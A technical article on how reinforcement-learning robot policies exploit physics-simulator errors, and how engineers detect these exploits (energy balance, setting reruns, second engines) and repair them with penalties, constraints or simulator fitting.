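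The nearest thing to a test comes from *BimanGrasp*, which generates two-handed grasps. In Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator that runs on the PhysX engine, 54 percent of its grasps succeeded. *BiDexGrasp* ran the same grasps in MuJoCo with less friction, where only about half as many succeeded and the penetration was more than a centimetre. Because the engine and the friction changed together, it is unclear which caused the drop. The grasps were also fixed, so there was no trained policy that could have learned to exploit either engine.

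### Limiting the reward for a doubtful measurement

Sometimes an engineer knows that a simulated measurement is unreliable but can't easily correct it. When Ma and colleagues trained a robot hand called LEAP to rotate a cube as far as possible in 20 seconds, inaccuracies in the simulator produced extreme readings of the cube's rotation speed. They limited how much a fast reading could count.

They don't say what caused the readings, but the name of the speed variable in the reward code suggests that the code divides the change in the cube's orientation by the time between steps. If the solver pushes a finger out of the cube and turns the cube by 0.1 radian in a 0.05-second step, the reading is 2 radians per second, even if the cube then stops.

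Ma and colleagues applied the limit most strictly when choosing among the language model's rewards. As in their walking experiment, they compared the rewards by a score from simulation. Here the score was the cube's rotation speed, and any speed above 0.25 radians per second counted as 0.25. Without the limit, a single false reading of 100 radians per second would have counted as much as 400 steps at the target speed, and the search could have selected a reward because of it.

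The reward that the policy trained on was less strict. Ma and colleagues told the language model that they wanted about 0.25 radians per second "for safety", but that faster rotation was acceptable. In the reward it wrote, the rotation term equals the speed ω up to 0.25, and above that it is

0.25 + 1 − exp(0.25 − ω)

This term rises as steeply as before just above the target, then levels off at 1.25. At 1 radian per second, it is 0.78. A false reading of 100 therefore adds about 1.25, five times the reward at the target speed, so a policy could still gain something by causing glitches. The reward also penalizes movement of the cube across the palm, with a weight of 3 per metre per second. A push that also shifted the cube at 0.4 m/s would therefore bring a penalty of 1.2, nearly as much as the glitch could add.

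On the real hand, the best policy turned the cube 9.39 radians in 20 seconds, averaging 0.47 radians per second. That is almost twice the speed at which the selection score stopped rising, so the limit didn't prevent fast rotation. Ma and colleagues' policies averaged 4.67 radians, compared with 3.24 for a policy trained with a human-designed setup. But the two setups differed in both the reward and the domain randomization, and Ma and colleagues didn't test their own setup without the limit, so we can't tell from these results how much the limit helped.

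## How can an exploit be detected before a hardware trial?

The exploit test compares one fixed policy's return in two versions of a simulator, so it needs no robot. Choosing what to change is difficult because a physics engine has dozens of settings. Engineers can narrow the choice by logging the physics during a run, then change the suspected setting and rerun the policy. Finally, they can run the policy in a different engine.

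### Logging what the reward leaves out

Most reward functions have terms for torque and jerky motion but none for how deep the feet sink into the ground or where the robot's energy comes from. The physics engine computes most of the data needed to log both.

| Quantity | What an exploit could look like | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration | Overlaps of a centimetre or more, just before the body rises or speeds up | Overlap that stands in for a soft foot |
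| Foot speed during contact | A foot under load that keeps sliding in a direction that helps the task | Ordinary slipping |
| Contact power (force times velocity at the contact) | Contacts that do positive work on the robot over a whole step | A springy foot that returns energy it stored earlier |
| Energy balance | The robot gains energy that no motor supplied | Small integration errors, or pushes that the test itself applies |
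| Peak torque | Spikes that last one or two physics steps, or full torque at high joint speed | A stumble |
| Frequency content of actions | A strong peak near the fastest motion the policy can command | A policy that amplifies sensor noise |

Logging the ratio of sideways to normal force at each foot also helps. If the ratio often exceeds the friction coefficient of the real floor, the gait needs more grip than the robot will have.

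The energy balance is the most general of these checks. Over any stretch of time,

ΔE = W_motor − W_loss + W_extra

where E is the robot's kinetic energy plus the potential energy of its height, W_motor is torque times joint speed added up over time, and W_loss is the energy lost to joint damping and sliding feet. W_extra is whatever remains. In a steady gait, E returns to the same value after every stride, so the motors must supply all the losses. A clearly positive W_extra means that the simulator is adding energy. Impact losses are hard to calculate, but leaving them out makes W_extra too low, so this omission can hide an exploit but can't create a false one.

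The balance can also detect energy that contact power misses. When PhysX's solver moves a body upward without changing its reported velocity, the balance can use the body's height to account for the added potential energy, which contact power leaves out.

Integrators add or remove some energy even in a healthy simulation, so how large W_extra must be to matter depends on the integrator. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, found that this drift limited what their checks could detect on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum. They advise against a fixed threshold and instead compare the suspect system with the normal variation of a reference system. This method located all fifteen planted faults when the observations were free of noise. For a walking policy, an earlier policy in the same simulator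 can serve as the reference.

The logs should record every physics step. Cassie's policy acted once every 32 steps, so a log at the policy's rate would miss most one-step torque spikes. A log that takes 50 samples a second would also show a foot vibrating at 60 cycles a second as a harmless-looking 10 cycles a second. Logging every step is slow, though. The tool that Zhou and colleagues built adds 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computing to each 4-millisecond step, so it suits evaluation runs better than training.

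Averages can hide a large error at one joint or moment. In one of Bora's experiments, a humanoid had to lift a leg, and the hip missed its target by 59 degrees, but the error averaged over all joints and the whole motion was only about 4 degrees. A log should therefore keep the largest penetration and torque, and when each occurred.

A log with no physics violations doesn't rule out an exploit, because a simulator's physics can be wrong but self-consistent. For example, a simulator's energy can balance perfectly even when its friction is too high. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports a related problem in a neural network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. An alarm based on whether the predicted motion was physically consistent scored 0.54 at spotting bad steps, where 0.5 is chance. An alarm that only counted the steps since the start scored 0.64.

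### Evaluation errors that look like behavior

Comparing scores across reruns works only if the scores reflect what the policy does. Bora found two errors in the evaluation itself that correcting the physics would not have fixed.

During training, a learning algorithm adds random noise to the actions so that the policy tries new things. In the leg-lift experiment, the training log put the height of the humanoid's foot at 61 to 69 percent of the target, but when Bora switched the noise off, the policy didn't lift the foot at all. The noise was strongest at the ankles, where it moved the target angles by about 40 degrees, compared with 6 degrees at the hips. It tipped the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's center of mass while the foot still carried about 360 newtons. Collecting more of the same data would not have corrected this figure. Bora fixed the measurement by evaluating the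 policy without noise and counting height only when the foot's contact force was below 1 newton.

Testing with noise can also hide a failure. *∇Mimic* (Lu and Chen, 2026) trained simulated G1 humanoids to copy 40 recorded motions and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect tracking. One policy scored 0.821 with noise in its actions, but without noise it scored 0.094 and fell in 39 of the 40 motions. The policy had apparently come to depend on the noise, much as one of the Khepera controllers did in 1995, though Lu and Chen didn't investigate the mechanism. Robots normally run without exploration noise, so the score without noise is the relevant one.

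Bora's other error came from a push test that started all the simulated robots together, waited a fixed time and pushed them. When pushed from one side, 88 percent fell at 0.5 m/s, but only 50 percent fell at 2.0 m/s.

The robots had started in step with each other, so every push came at the same point in the step cycle. A robot with one foot in the air is easier to knock over than one with both feet down, so the test measured the fall rate at only one phase of the cycle. Adding more robots would not have corrected this bias. Bora then pushed each robot at a random time within a one-second window, which is longer than a step cycle. The fall rates for walking robots became 3, 27, 35 and 47 percent for pushes of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m/s. An apparent difference between left and right also disappeared.

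The way a test combines its results can also mislead. Bora's script was supposed to find the largest push the robots survived in every direction. Instead, it reported the largest push with no falls in at least one direction, even though 38 percent of the robots had fallen in another.

### Changing one setting at a time

Once the engineer has found a suspected exploit in the logs and has a trustworthy score, they can rerun the policy with one physical setting changed and everything else fixed. Repeating the original run first shows how much the score varies when nothing is changed. When Lu and Chen scored the same policy twice in the same engine, the results differed by up to about 0.004 if no robot fell, and by 0.01 to 0.04 if one did.

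| Change | Expected result for an ordinary gait | Inference from a large drop |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller time step | Little change | The policy depends on errors from coarse steps |
| More solver iterations | Little change | It depends on contact forces that the solver had not finished computing |
| Lower friction | A little more slipping | It needs grip close to the simulated limit |
| Softer contact | Feet sink slightly deeper | It depends on the floor pushing back at once |
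| Stiffer contact | Slightly sharper impacts | It uses the floor as a cushion or a spring |
| Lower cap on depenetration speed | No visible change | It gains energy when the solver removes an overlap |

These inferences assume that the rerun changed nothing else. If the PD controller runs at every physics step, a smaller step also makes the controller run more often, so its rate has to stay fixed. A finer setting can strengthen an artifact, as extra solver iterations did with the can in the basket. A shorter time step can also strengthen one in PhysX, because the solver then removes the same overlap in less time.

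A drop in return when a simulator setting changes shows that the policy depends on that setting, but not which value is right. Suppose a policy's return falls by 40 percent when the friction coefficient is lowered from 1 to 0.5. The drop is evidence of an exploit if the real floor's coefficient is 0.5, but if it is 1, the policy has learned to use grip it will actually have. The simulator gives the same result in both cases, so only measuring the floor can distinguish them.

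Time steps and solver iterations are partial exceptions. Shorter steps and more iterations normally bring the engine closer to an exact solution of its equations, so there is at least a better direction in which to change these settings, although the equations themselves can still be wrong.

A higher score isn't proof either. In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used MuJoCo to run a policy for a four-legged robot with an arm. With default settings, the robot's feet slid while it stood still. When they raised the stiffness of friction relative to the normal force from 1 to 100, the sliding almost stopped and the velocity error while standing fell to 0.00. Liu and colleagues consider the low error artificial because it comes from unrealistically strong grip. That is debatable, since a real rubber foot doesn't creep across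 the floor either, and the rerun alone can't show whether the low error is realistic.

Lu and Chen report the clearest published example of rerunning humanoid policies with one simulator setting changed. The policies came from InstantTrack, another method for copying recorded motions, which normally trains with collisions between the robot's own limbs switched off, so an arm can pass through a leg. They scored 0.87 with self-collisions off, and 0.75 when Lu and Chen switched self-collisions on in MuJoCo and changed nothing else. Using 10 or 100 solver iterations made no measurable difference.

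This meets the definition of a physics exploit because the return depended on limbs passing through each other and fell when self-collisions were turned on. We can't run the usual control for brittleness, which is to change the setting in the opposite direction, because self-collisions were already off in training. The recorded motions may also bring the limbs too close together for the robot's body, so that copying them accurately requires overlap. But InstantTrack reached 0.89 when Lu and Chen trained it with self-collisions on, so a policy didn't need the overlap to score well.

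If every policy does badly when rerun in a different simulation, the result is weak evidence of exploitation. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) compared three training methods on the humanoid TOCABI. They trained policies in Isaac Gym and tested them in MuJoCo at a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s. In one test, they added a spring to every joint that pulled it back toward its starting angle. The average speed fell from 0.42 to 0.00 m/s for policies trained with domain randomization, and from 0.83 to 0.36 m/s for the most robust method. No policy had trained with such springs, so all would probably have struggled whether or not they exploited physics errors.

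Another of their tests combined soft ground, rough terrain and different feet. All three policies trained with domain randomization fell within six seconds, while all three from the most robust method kept walking. The same thing happened on a real gym mat, although all the methods had done about equally well on the laboratory floor. A combined test like this helps find fragile policies, but it can't identify why they fail because three things changed at once.

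### Running the policy in a second engine

A sim-to-sim test changes the contact model, the solver and the integrator together. It can therefore expose an error nobody suspected, but it gives little information about the cause.

*Humanoid-Gym* (Gu, Wang and Chen, 2024) includes this test in a public training package for humanoids. Policies train in Isaac Gym and then run in MuJoCo, on flat and uneven ground, before anyone puts them on a robot. Gu and colleagues first adjusted MuJoCo to match the real machine. When they made a leg follow a sine wave in MuJoCo and on the robot, the joint angles were nearly identical. They also plotted the angle and speed of a knee and an ankle during walking, and MuJoCo's curves were closer to the real ones than Isaac Gym's. They say their policies crossed both kinds of terrain but give no success rates.

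Later work tests policies in a second simulator. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained the G1 to copy 14 motions in one simulator at a time and then tested the policies in MuJoCo, without domain randomization. *UniLab* (2026) transferred G1 policies in both directions between MuJoCoUni, a version of MuJoCo, and another simulator, MotrixSim.

| Source | Task | Trained in | Tested in | Success where trained | Success in the other |
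|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 14 motions | Isaac Gym | MuJoCo | 100% | 50% |
| Lei and colleagues | 14 motions | Isaac Sim | MuJoCo | 96% | 4% |
| Lei and colleagues | 14 motions | Genesis | MuJoCo | 100% | 12% |
| *UniLab* | Walking | MotrixSim | MuJoCoUni | 100% | 100% |
| *UniLab* | Walking | MuJoCoUni | MotrixSim | 100% | 100% |
| *UniLab* | Shuttle run | MotrixSim | MuJoCoUni | 100% | 92% |
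| *UniLab* | Shuttle run | MuJoCoUni | MotrixSim | 97% | 91% |

Testing each policy in the other's simulator can show whether a policy does worse because it adapted to its own simulator or because the other one is harder. If MuJoCo were simply harder, policies trained in either simulator would do worse there. In the shuttle run, each policy did worse outside the simulator it trained in, which suggests that each had adapted to its own. The evidence is stronger for the MotrixSim policy, because the MuJoCo policy's drop from 97 to 91 percent could well be chance with 100 runs per test.

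The large failures in *PolySim* are hard to interpret. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both run on PhysX, yet policies trained in Isaac Gym succeeded only 32 percent of the time in Isaac Sim, and those trained in Isaac Sim succeeded only 14 percent of the time in Isaac Gym. Differences in settings or in the motor model may account for much of this. Before comparing two engines, an engineer has to match friction, controller gains, time step, masses, units and action scaling. Lei and colleagues built software to do this but still list mismatches from the solvers and integrators.

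One small mismatch can make a robot fall. *SKooP* (D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-legged robot to stand and move on its hind legs in Isaac Gym, which by default gives the spinning parts of the motors no inertia. The policy failed in MuJoCo when this inertia was also zero, but stayed up in every listed test when it was set to 0.005 kg·m². Real motors always have some inertia, so the failure at zero is not evidence about how the policy would do on the real robot. Even with this inertia, the policy's squared turning error at the standard friction was about three times as large in MuJoCo as in Isaac Gym.

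The result also depends on which second engine the engineer picks. For one motion, Lei and colleagues trained a policy in Isaac Gym with domain randomization. It succeeded every time in Genesis and 10 percent of the time in MuJoCo.

### What agreement between engines is worth

Two engines can agree because they share the same error. Lu and Chen scored their final policies in MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics cards, and in their own engine, and the average was 0.930 in both. Their engine uses MuJoCo's contact equations, and its velocities typically differ from MuJoCo's by about one part in a million after one 20-millisecond control step. The agreement is good evidence that they programmed the equations correctly, but it doesn't show whether the equations describe a real floor. Velocities from Genesis, another engine, differed from MuJoCo's by about 5 percent in the same comparison,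 so Genesis would be a more independent check.

Physics engines with different solvers can still share errors in the inputs an engineer gives them. *RFW-W* (2026) describes a test in which the same 2,257 objects fell to the ground in PyBullet, MuJoCo, Genesis and Isaac Sim. For 81 percent of the objects, the pass or fail result was the same in all four engines, including cases where the object failed in every engine. The engines used the same estimated physical properties and collision shapes, so a wrong mass would have affected all four.

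When physics engines disagree, the real robot's behavior doesn't always match one of them. In Isaac Gym, Liu and colleagues' robot kept twisting from side to side when it held its arm low. It didn't do this in MuJoCo, and the real robot showed no persistent oscillation in that pose. But with the arm held high, the real robot's body shook, even though that pose had the smallest average turning error in Isaac Gym. Checking how well simulated rankings of policies match real ones requires trials on the robot.

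### A worked diagnosis

The robot, the policies and all the numbers in this example are invented.

A 12 kg four-legged robot trains in a physics engine with hard contacts and a 5-millisecond time step. At a commanded speed of 1.5 m/s, it reaches 1.31 m/s. The engineer halves the penalty on changes in action and retrains. The new policy reaches 1.48 m/s with a springy trot that looks good on video. Oddly, the motors now do less work even though the robot moves faster.

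The logs cover many strides of 0.4 seconds each. Under the old policy, the motors supply 9 joules per stride, and joint damping and sliding feet dissipate 8. W_extra is therefore 8 − 9 = −1 joule, which is plausible because the log omits impact losses. Under the new policy, the motors supply 4 joules and the losses total 9, so W_extra is +5 joules, enough to lift the robot by 4 centimetres in every stride.

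The other measurements narrow down the source. The hind feet sink 9 millimetres into the floor on landing, and the contact power turns positive as they come out. The ratio of sideways to normal force never exceeds 0.45, well under the simulated friction coefficient of 0.8, so extra grip is an unlikely cause. The frequency spectrum of the actions peaks at the stride frequency and shows nothing near 25 cycles a second, the highest frequency the policy could command.

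The engineer suspects that the feet sink too far within one coarse step and that the solver then pushes them out too fast. The reruns start at random phases without exploration noise, and the PD controller updates every 10 milliseconds throughout. The two policies have different reward weights, so each percentage is relative to that policy's own original return.

| Rerun | New policy | Old policy |
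|---|---|---|
| Same settings, new random seeds | 99% | 101% |
| Time step of 2.5 ms | 71% | 98% |
| Time step of 10 ms | 106% | 95% |
| Four times the solver iterations | 98% | 100% |
| Friction coefficient of 0.5 | 95% | 94% |

Halving the time step cuts the new policy's return by 29 percent and reduces W_extra to almost nothing. Doubling the time step raises the return, which would not happen if the policy were merely brittle. The finer step barely affects the old policy. If the old policy had also lost 29 percent of its return, the engineer would have had to look for something else that the time step changed.

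In MuJoCo, both policies fall immediately. This is suspicious because the old policy showed no sign of an exploit. The engineer finds no motor inertia in the imported robot model and enters the value from the manufacturer's data sheet. After that, neither policy falls. The old one walks at 1.27 m/s and the new one at 1.12 m/s.

The new policy is exploiting energy that the contact solver adds at coarse time steps. These tests don't measure how fast the real robot would walk, and they can't detect errors that both engines share. But they do change the choice of weights, because at the finer time step the old policy walks at 1.29 m/s and the new one at 1.10 m/s. The smaller penalty on action changes made the robot slower.

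## Should the repair be a new weight, a hard limit or a better simulator?

The engineer in the invented example can get rid of the springy trot in three ways: raise a penalty until the trot no longer earns the highest reward, set a hard limit on something the trot needs, or shorten the time step so that the solver stops adding energy. A repair that suits one exploit can make another worse. The trot takes 4 joules of motor work per 0.4-second stride, or 10 watts, while the old gait takes 22.5 watts. A 15-watt limit on motor power would therefore rule out the old gait and allow the trot.

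| Repair | What the engineer needs | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or heavier penalty | A quantity that the exploit increases | Training runs to find the weight | The exploit still pays, or the robot stops moving |
| Hard limit | The same quantity, and a value it must not exceed | A changed learning algorithm | Training finds no policy within the limit |
| Better simulator | The location of the error, or data from the robot | Experiments, and often slower simulation | Errors that the data don't cover remain |

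### Penalties aimed at artifacts

Cha and colleagues' reward for the humanoid TOCABI has three terms relevant to contact artifacts. One of them, the contact-power term, subtracts 0.015 for each watt of force times velocity at the feet. A stationary foot gets no penalty, however much weight it carries. The penalty is 0.75 per step for a foot that slides at 0.1 m/s against 500 newtons of friction, and 1.5 for one that the solver pushes upward at that speed with 1,000 newtons. For comparison, perfect tracking of forward speed adds 1.2. Like a log of contact power, the term misses pushes that don't show in the reported velocity.

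At each policy step when a foot is within 10 centimetres of the ground, the landing-speed term subtracts 2 from the reward for every metre per second by which the foot's speed exceeds 1.5 m/s. A foot coming down at 2 m/s takes about six policy steps to cover that distance, so the total penalty for the landing is about 6.

The impact term penalizes any landing force above 1,100 newtons, about 1.1 times the robot's weight, by half the square of the excess. If the code uses newtons, as the formula suggests, a landing at 1,200 newtons gives a penalty of 5,000, while all the positive terms together add about 13 per step. A penalty that steep is effectively a hard limit. Because the landing and impact terms have thresholds, they penalize a gentle walk no more than standing still. Cha and colleagues report no training run without these terms, so the terms' effect on the hardware results is unknown.

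The form of a penalty can create an exploit. Motor work is negative when another force moves the joint against its motor. A penalty on signed work then becomes a reward, which a contact solver can produce by pushing a leg backward. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) penalizes the absolute value of the work for this reason.

In *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks*, Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti (2019) used a penalty to guard against errors in the simulated motors and joints. They trained a one-legged robot, which could only move up and down, to hop. The simulator had no delays, joint friction or flexible parts, so a policy could change its commands very quickly without harm. On the real leg, these rapid changes caused oscillations.

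Their best policies chose both the target angle of each joint and the gain of the PD controller, so they could produce the same torque in many ways. Two newton-metres can come from a target 1 radian away with a gain of 2, or from one 0.2 radians away with a gain of 10. To favor targets that the joint can reach, they added the term

r = −k ‖q_target(t) − q(t+1)‖²

where q(t+1) is the angle one step after the command and k is the weight. A penalty on the distance between the target and the current angle would have charged for every movement and favored standing still. This term costs nothing if the joint arrives where the policy sent it, however far it moves.

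With the term in place, all six policies that Bogdanovic and colleagues evaluated hopped on the real leg at the first attempt, and the best one jumped higher than they had previously achieved on that robot. They call the term crucial, but the six successes are weaker evidence for that than they seem. The six exclude policies with fixed gains of 6 or more, which were unstable on hardware. The remaining fixed-gain policies behaved almost the same with the term as without it, so the term can hardly explain their success.

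The main advantage of penalties is that they are easy to add. An engineer can write one in a few minutes, without a threshold or any data from the robot, and a well-chosen penalty can replace several others. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021) found that an energy penalty also reduced torque, foot slip and joint speed, though the reward had no separate terms for them. Policies trained without the penalty tapped their feet at high frequency, which the researchers considered unusable on a real robot. When the penalty was included, the robot learned to stand still before it learned to walk.

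### When standing still becomes the best policy

Suppose a robot's target walking speed is 0.5 m/s. Its tracking term has a weight of 1 and the same bell-shaped curve as before, and the engineer adds a penalty on contact power with weight w. The speeds and powers below are invented. The last four columns give the reward per step at four values of w.

| Behavior | Speed | Contact power | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
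|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrating exploit | 0.5 m/s | 60 W | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.40 | −2.00 |
| Good walk | 0.4 m/s | 20 W | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| Clumsy first steps | 0.2 m/s | 100 W | 0.65 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −4.30 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 W | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The exploit gets the highest reward when the penalty weight is below 0.001, and the good walk gets the highest reward between 0.001 and 0.03. Above 0.03, the penalty still suppresses the exploit, but standing still gets the highest reward.

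The range that works in practice is narrower, because a policy walks clumsily before it learns to walk well. Above a weight of about 0.0033, clumsy steps earn less than standing. At 0.01, the good walk earns twice as much as standing, but training may never reach it. Bogdanovic and colleagues describe this problem with the hopping leg, where policies got stuck holding the leg upright and fully extended. They note that the penalty for the first bad landings outweighed the reward for jumping.

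A common remedy is to phase the penalty in. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, multiply their energy and landing penalties by a factor that starts at zero and typically reaches one half after 500 training iterations. With this schedule and a final weight of 0.01, clumsy steps in the example would earn more reward than standing for nearly 300 iterations, which may be long enough for training to find a walking gait. No schedule helps at a final weight of 0.05, because standing is then the best policy.

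The safe range also depends on the commanded speed. If the robot is told to walk at 0.2 m/s, standing still earns 0.85. A walk that again misses its target by 0.1 m/s and produces 20 watts of contact power earns less than standing still at any weight above about 0.0055. A policy trained with a weight of 0.01 could therefore walk well at 0.5 m/s but stand still when told to walk slowly. An engineer who tests only the faster speed would not notice.

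*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a sweep of the reward weight on power loss for a small four-legged robot, simulated at a commanded speed of 1.5 m/s. As the weight rose, power consumption fell and the speed error grew. Weights of 3 to 4 cut power consumption by more than 30 percent with a slight loss of accuracy, while training failed at weights above 10.

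### Limits in physical units

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the weight with a bound:

maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b

Here C(π) is the expected amount of some measured quantity, such as motor energy, and b is the most the engineer will allow. A widely used way to solve this, the Lagrangian method, trains the policy to maximize J − λ(C − b) and keeps adjusting λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + β (C − b))

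where β is a small step size. While the policy exceeds the limit, λ rises and the excess becomes more expensive. Once the policy is within the limit, λ falls again. So λ is still a penalty weight, but the algorithm sets it, and the engineer only has to choose b.

*ECO* applied this to BRUCE, a 4.8 kg humanoid that is 70 cm tall. For walking at 0.1 m/s, it limited motor energy to 60 joules per 24-second episode, an average of 2.5 watts. A second limit kept the robot's left and right sides symmetric, because the robot walked unnaturally without it.

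The researchers also trained ordinary policies with an energy penalty, trying nine weights between 0.001 and 0.1. Low weights didn't reduce energy use, high weights made the robot fall, and none gave a satisfactory balance. On the real robot, they compared both kinds of policy with model predictive control, which plans each movement from a model of the robot. Each row averages ten runs of ten seconds.

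| Controller | Speed on BRUCE | Motor power on BRUCE |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 0.124 m/s | 9.1 ± 5.0 W |
| Energy penalty | 0.126 m/s | 3.9 ± 1.8 W |
| Energy limit | 0.122 m/s | 1.7 ± 0.8 W |

The researchers picked runs with similar speeds from a larger set, which makes the comparison fairer, but their choice of runs could still have biased it. The policy with the limit also walked with straighter knees and lighter steps. In the training simulator, the two learned policies had been closer, at 3.1 and 2.2 watts.

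This is the best evidence for limits over weights, though the limit didn't eliminate tuning. The reward kept twelve other terms with hand-set weights, and the researchers had to search for the 60-joule limit. The penalty policy used about 100 joules, so they tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 and kept the lowest that gave stable walking. A finer search found that 50 also worked. Still, an engineer can judge whether a limit of 60 joules is plausible for a small robot, which isn't possible for a weight of 0.03.

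Limits can also interfere with each other. In *ECO*, the robot fell sooner when limits on self-collision, foot clearance and foot speed at contact were added, and no algorithm tested met the self-collision limit. Limits worked better on several legged robots in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023), where only one reward coefficient needed tuning. *ECO* suggests that humanoids may be harder because their feet cover a smaller area, which leaves fewer workable gaits.

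A limit on total energy permits short spikes, and many contact artifacts last only a step or two. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, check every step instead. When the policy breaks a limit, the algorithm multiplies the reward from that step onward by 1 − δ, where

δ = p · min(1, excess / largest recent excess)

and p is the maximum termination probability for that limit. The simulated robot keeps moving, so the policy can learn to recover. One step at δ = 0.05 costs 5 percent of the reward to come. A policy that commits the same violation at every step loses about 84 percent with their discount factor of 0.99, because the losses compound.

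Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo12 with limits that include 3 newton-metres of torque per joint and 50 newtons of force per foot. The real robot crossed stairs, a slope and a platform in 79 percent of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 percent of the time. When they set p to 1 for every limit, the robot earned no reward in training, probably because an untrained robot always breaks some limit. They therefore kept p at 1 for foot forces and for knee and body collisions. For the other limits, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

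Limits softened in this way again let the policy trade violations for reward. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that the best policy will generally accept some violations if the extra reward exceeds the expected loss. The method also works only if the rewards are never negative, as does Tang and colleagues' discount for overlapping parts.

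*Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (Kim, Fahmi and colleagues, 2026) ends the whole episode the first time the robot violates a limit on landing speed, motor power, torque, wheel speed or joint angles. The robot, a bicycle with a heavy jointed body on top, does front flips. It shuts itself down if it draws too much current and can break if it lands too fast, so it has no chance to recover.

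They start with loose limits and tighten them as the policy improves, to avoid the failure that Chane-Sane's group had. They also start half of the episodes at random points in an example flip, so the policy can practice landing before it can take off. Two real robots performed the flip. In simulation, refining the example raised the success rate from 49 to 93 percent of episodes. The original example came from a controller that ignored the limits.

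### Correcting the simulator

Penalties and limits leave the physics error in the simulator and make exploiting it unrewarding or forbidden, so a later change of weights can make the exploit rewarding again. Correcting the physics removes the extra reward whatever the weights are.

*The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot built for reinforcement learning research, gives a small example of fixing the simulator. The robot's designers wanted to prevent high-frequency leg motion from making the simulated robot slide along the floor, and they did not need a new reward term to do it. They measured a friction coefficient of 0.6 between foot and ground and entered it in MuJoCo, then changed the two settings that control the softness and damping of contacts. *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) automates the adjustment by searching for the friction and the two contact settings that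 best reproduce recorded motions of real objects.

Bjelonic and colleagues correct the joints and motors. They call their method PACE, a name it shares with another walking paper mentioned earlier. The robot hangs in the air, and its legs follow a wave that gets steadily faster, for about 20 seconds. The method then replays the same commands in 4,096 simulated copies and searches for the parameters that minimize

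(1/k) Σ ‖q_real − q_sim‖²

the average squared difference between real and simulated joint angles over k time steps. Each joint has four parameters: inertia, damping, friction and an offset in its angle. One delay applies to the whole robot, so a robot with 12 joints has 49 parameters. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on a single graphics card.

After fitting the simulator, Bjelonic and colleagues train with four reward terms: one for speed tracking and penalties on energy, collisions and foot speed at landing. Three quadrupeds weighing between 4 and 53 kg use the same reward weights, except that the smallest has a larger energy penalty. The Go1 reward described earlier has twelve terms. Bjelonic and colleagues argue that engineers often add terms to make up for errors in the simulator. These results fit that view, but nobody tested the four-term reward against a longer one in the same fitted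 simulator.

They tested the simulator with the reward held constant. For ANYmal, the heaviest of the three robots, they trained one policy without a motor model, one with the fitted parameters and one with a neural network that imitates the motors. When commanded to walk forward at 1 m/s, the robot running the first policy lost control within about three seconds and hung from its safety crane. With either of the other two policies, it walked steadily at about 0.85 m/s. The original version of the neural network needed about four minutes of data from torque sensors, while the fitted parameters needed only joint angles.

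On a running track, ANYmal covered 4.1 km on one battery charge at a cost of transport of 1.27. An older ANYmal with an earlier controller had covered 2.6 km at 1.86. The later run used 32 percent less energy per metre per newton of weight, but the robot, the controller and the weather all differed, so the fitting may account for only part of the reduction.

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same kind of fitting on an industrial arm and reduced the joint error to below 2 degrees. The researchers first had to make the simulated controller compute torques exactly as the real one did, because a default setting in the simulator did not match the real controller.

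Fitting corrects only the errors that show up in the data. ANYmal ran at about 4 m/s in simulation but peaked near 3 m/s on the ground, because its battery supplies at most 32 amperes and the simulator didn't include that limit. Data from legs swinging in the air also contain no information about ground contact, and Bjelonic and colleagues leave the contact settings unfitted. The fitted values aren't always physically correct. In another of their robots, the fitted inertia of one hip joint was four times what they expected from its motor, apparently because it also compensated for errors in the modelled weight of the leg. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) considers some remaining error inevitable after any such fitting.

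Some penalties would be needed even in a perfect simulator. Bjelonic and colleagues penalize fast landings because they wear out the gears and make noise, so this penalty reflects what the engineer wants rather than a physics error. Their energy term also shows that making a reward more realistic can make physics errors exploitable. On two of the robots, the term counts 30 percent of negative motor work as recovered energy, since real motors can return energy to the battery. A contact error that pushes the legs against their motors could therefore lower the penalty.

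### Choosing by what the engineer knows

If an engineer has located the artifact through reruns, they should repair the simulator and leave the weights unchanged until the policy has been retrained. In the springy-trot example, halving the time step roughly doubles the physics computation. If that is too much, the engineer could keep training at 5 milliseconds and score every candidate set of weights at 2.5. The policy might still learn the exploit, but the scores would no longer favor weights that produce it.

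Sometimes the engineer can measure an exploit's effects but can't correct their cause. For example, the logs may show torque spikes or violent landings that no simulator setting explains. A hard limit is then the better choice if the robot's data sheet or a bench test gives a value for it. Ending the episode or its reward suits events that do damage in a single step, while a limit on the total suits energy and heat. If no value is known, a penalty that starts just above the level of an ordinary gait is safer than one that starts at zero, and phasing it in reduces the risk that the robot stands still. Both the limit and the penalty work only if the exploit increases the measured quantity, so motor energy is the wrong quantity to use for the springy trot.

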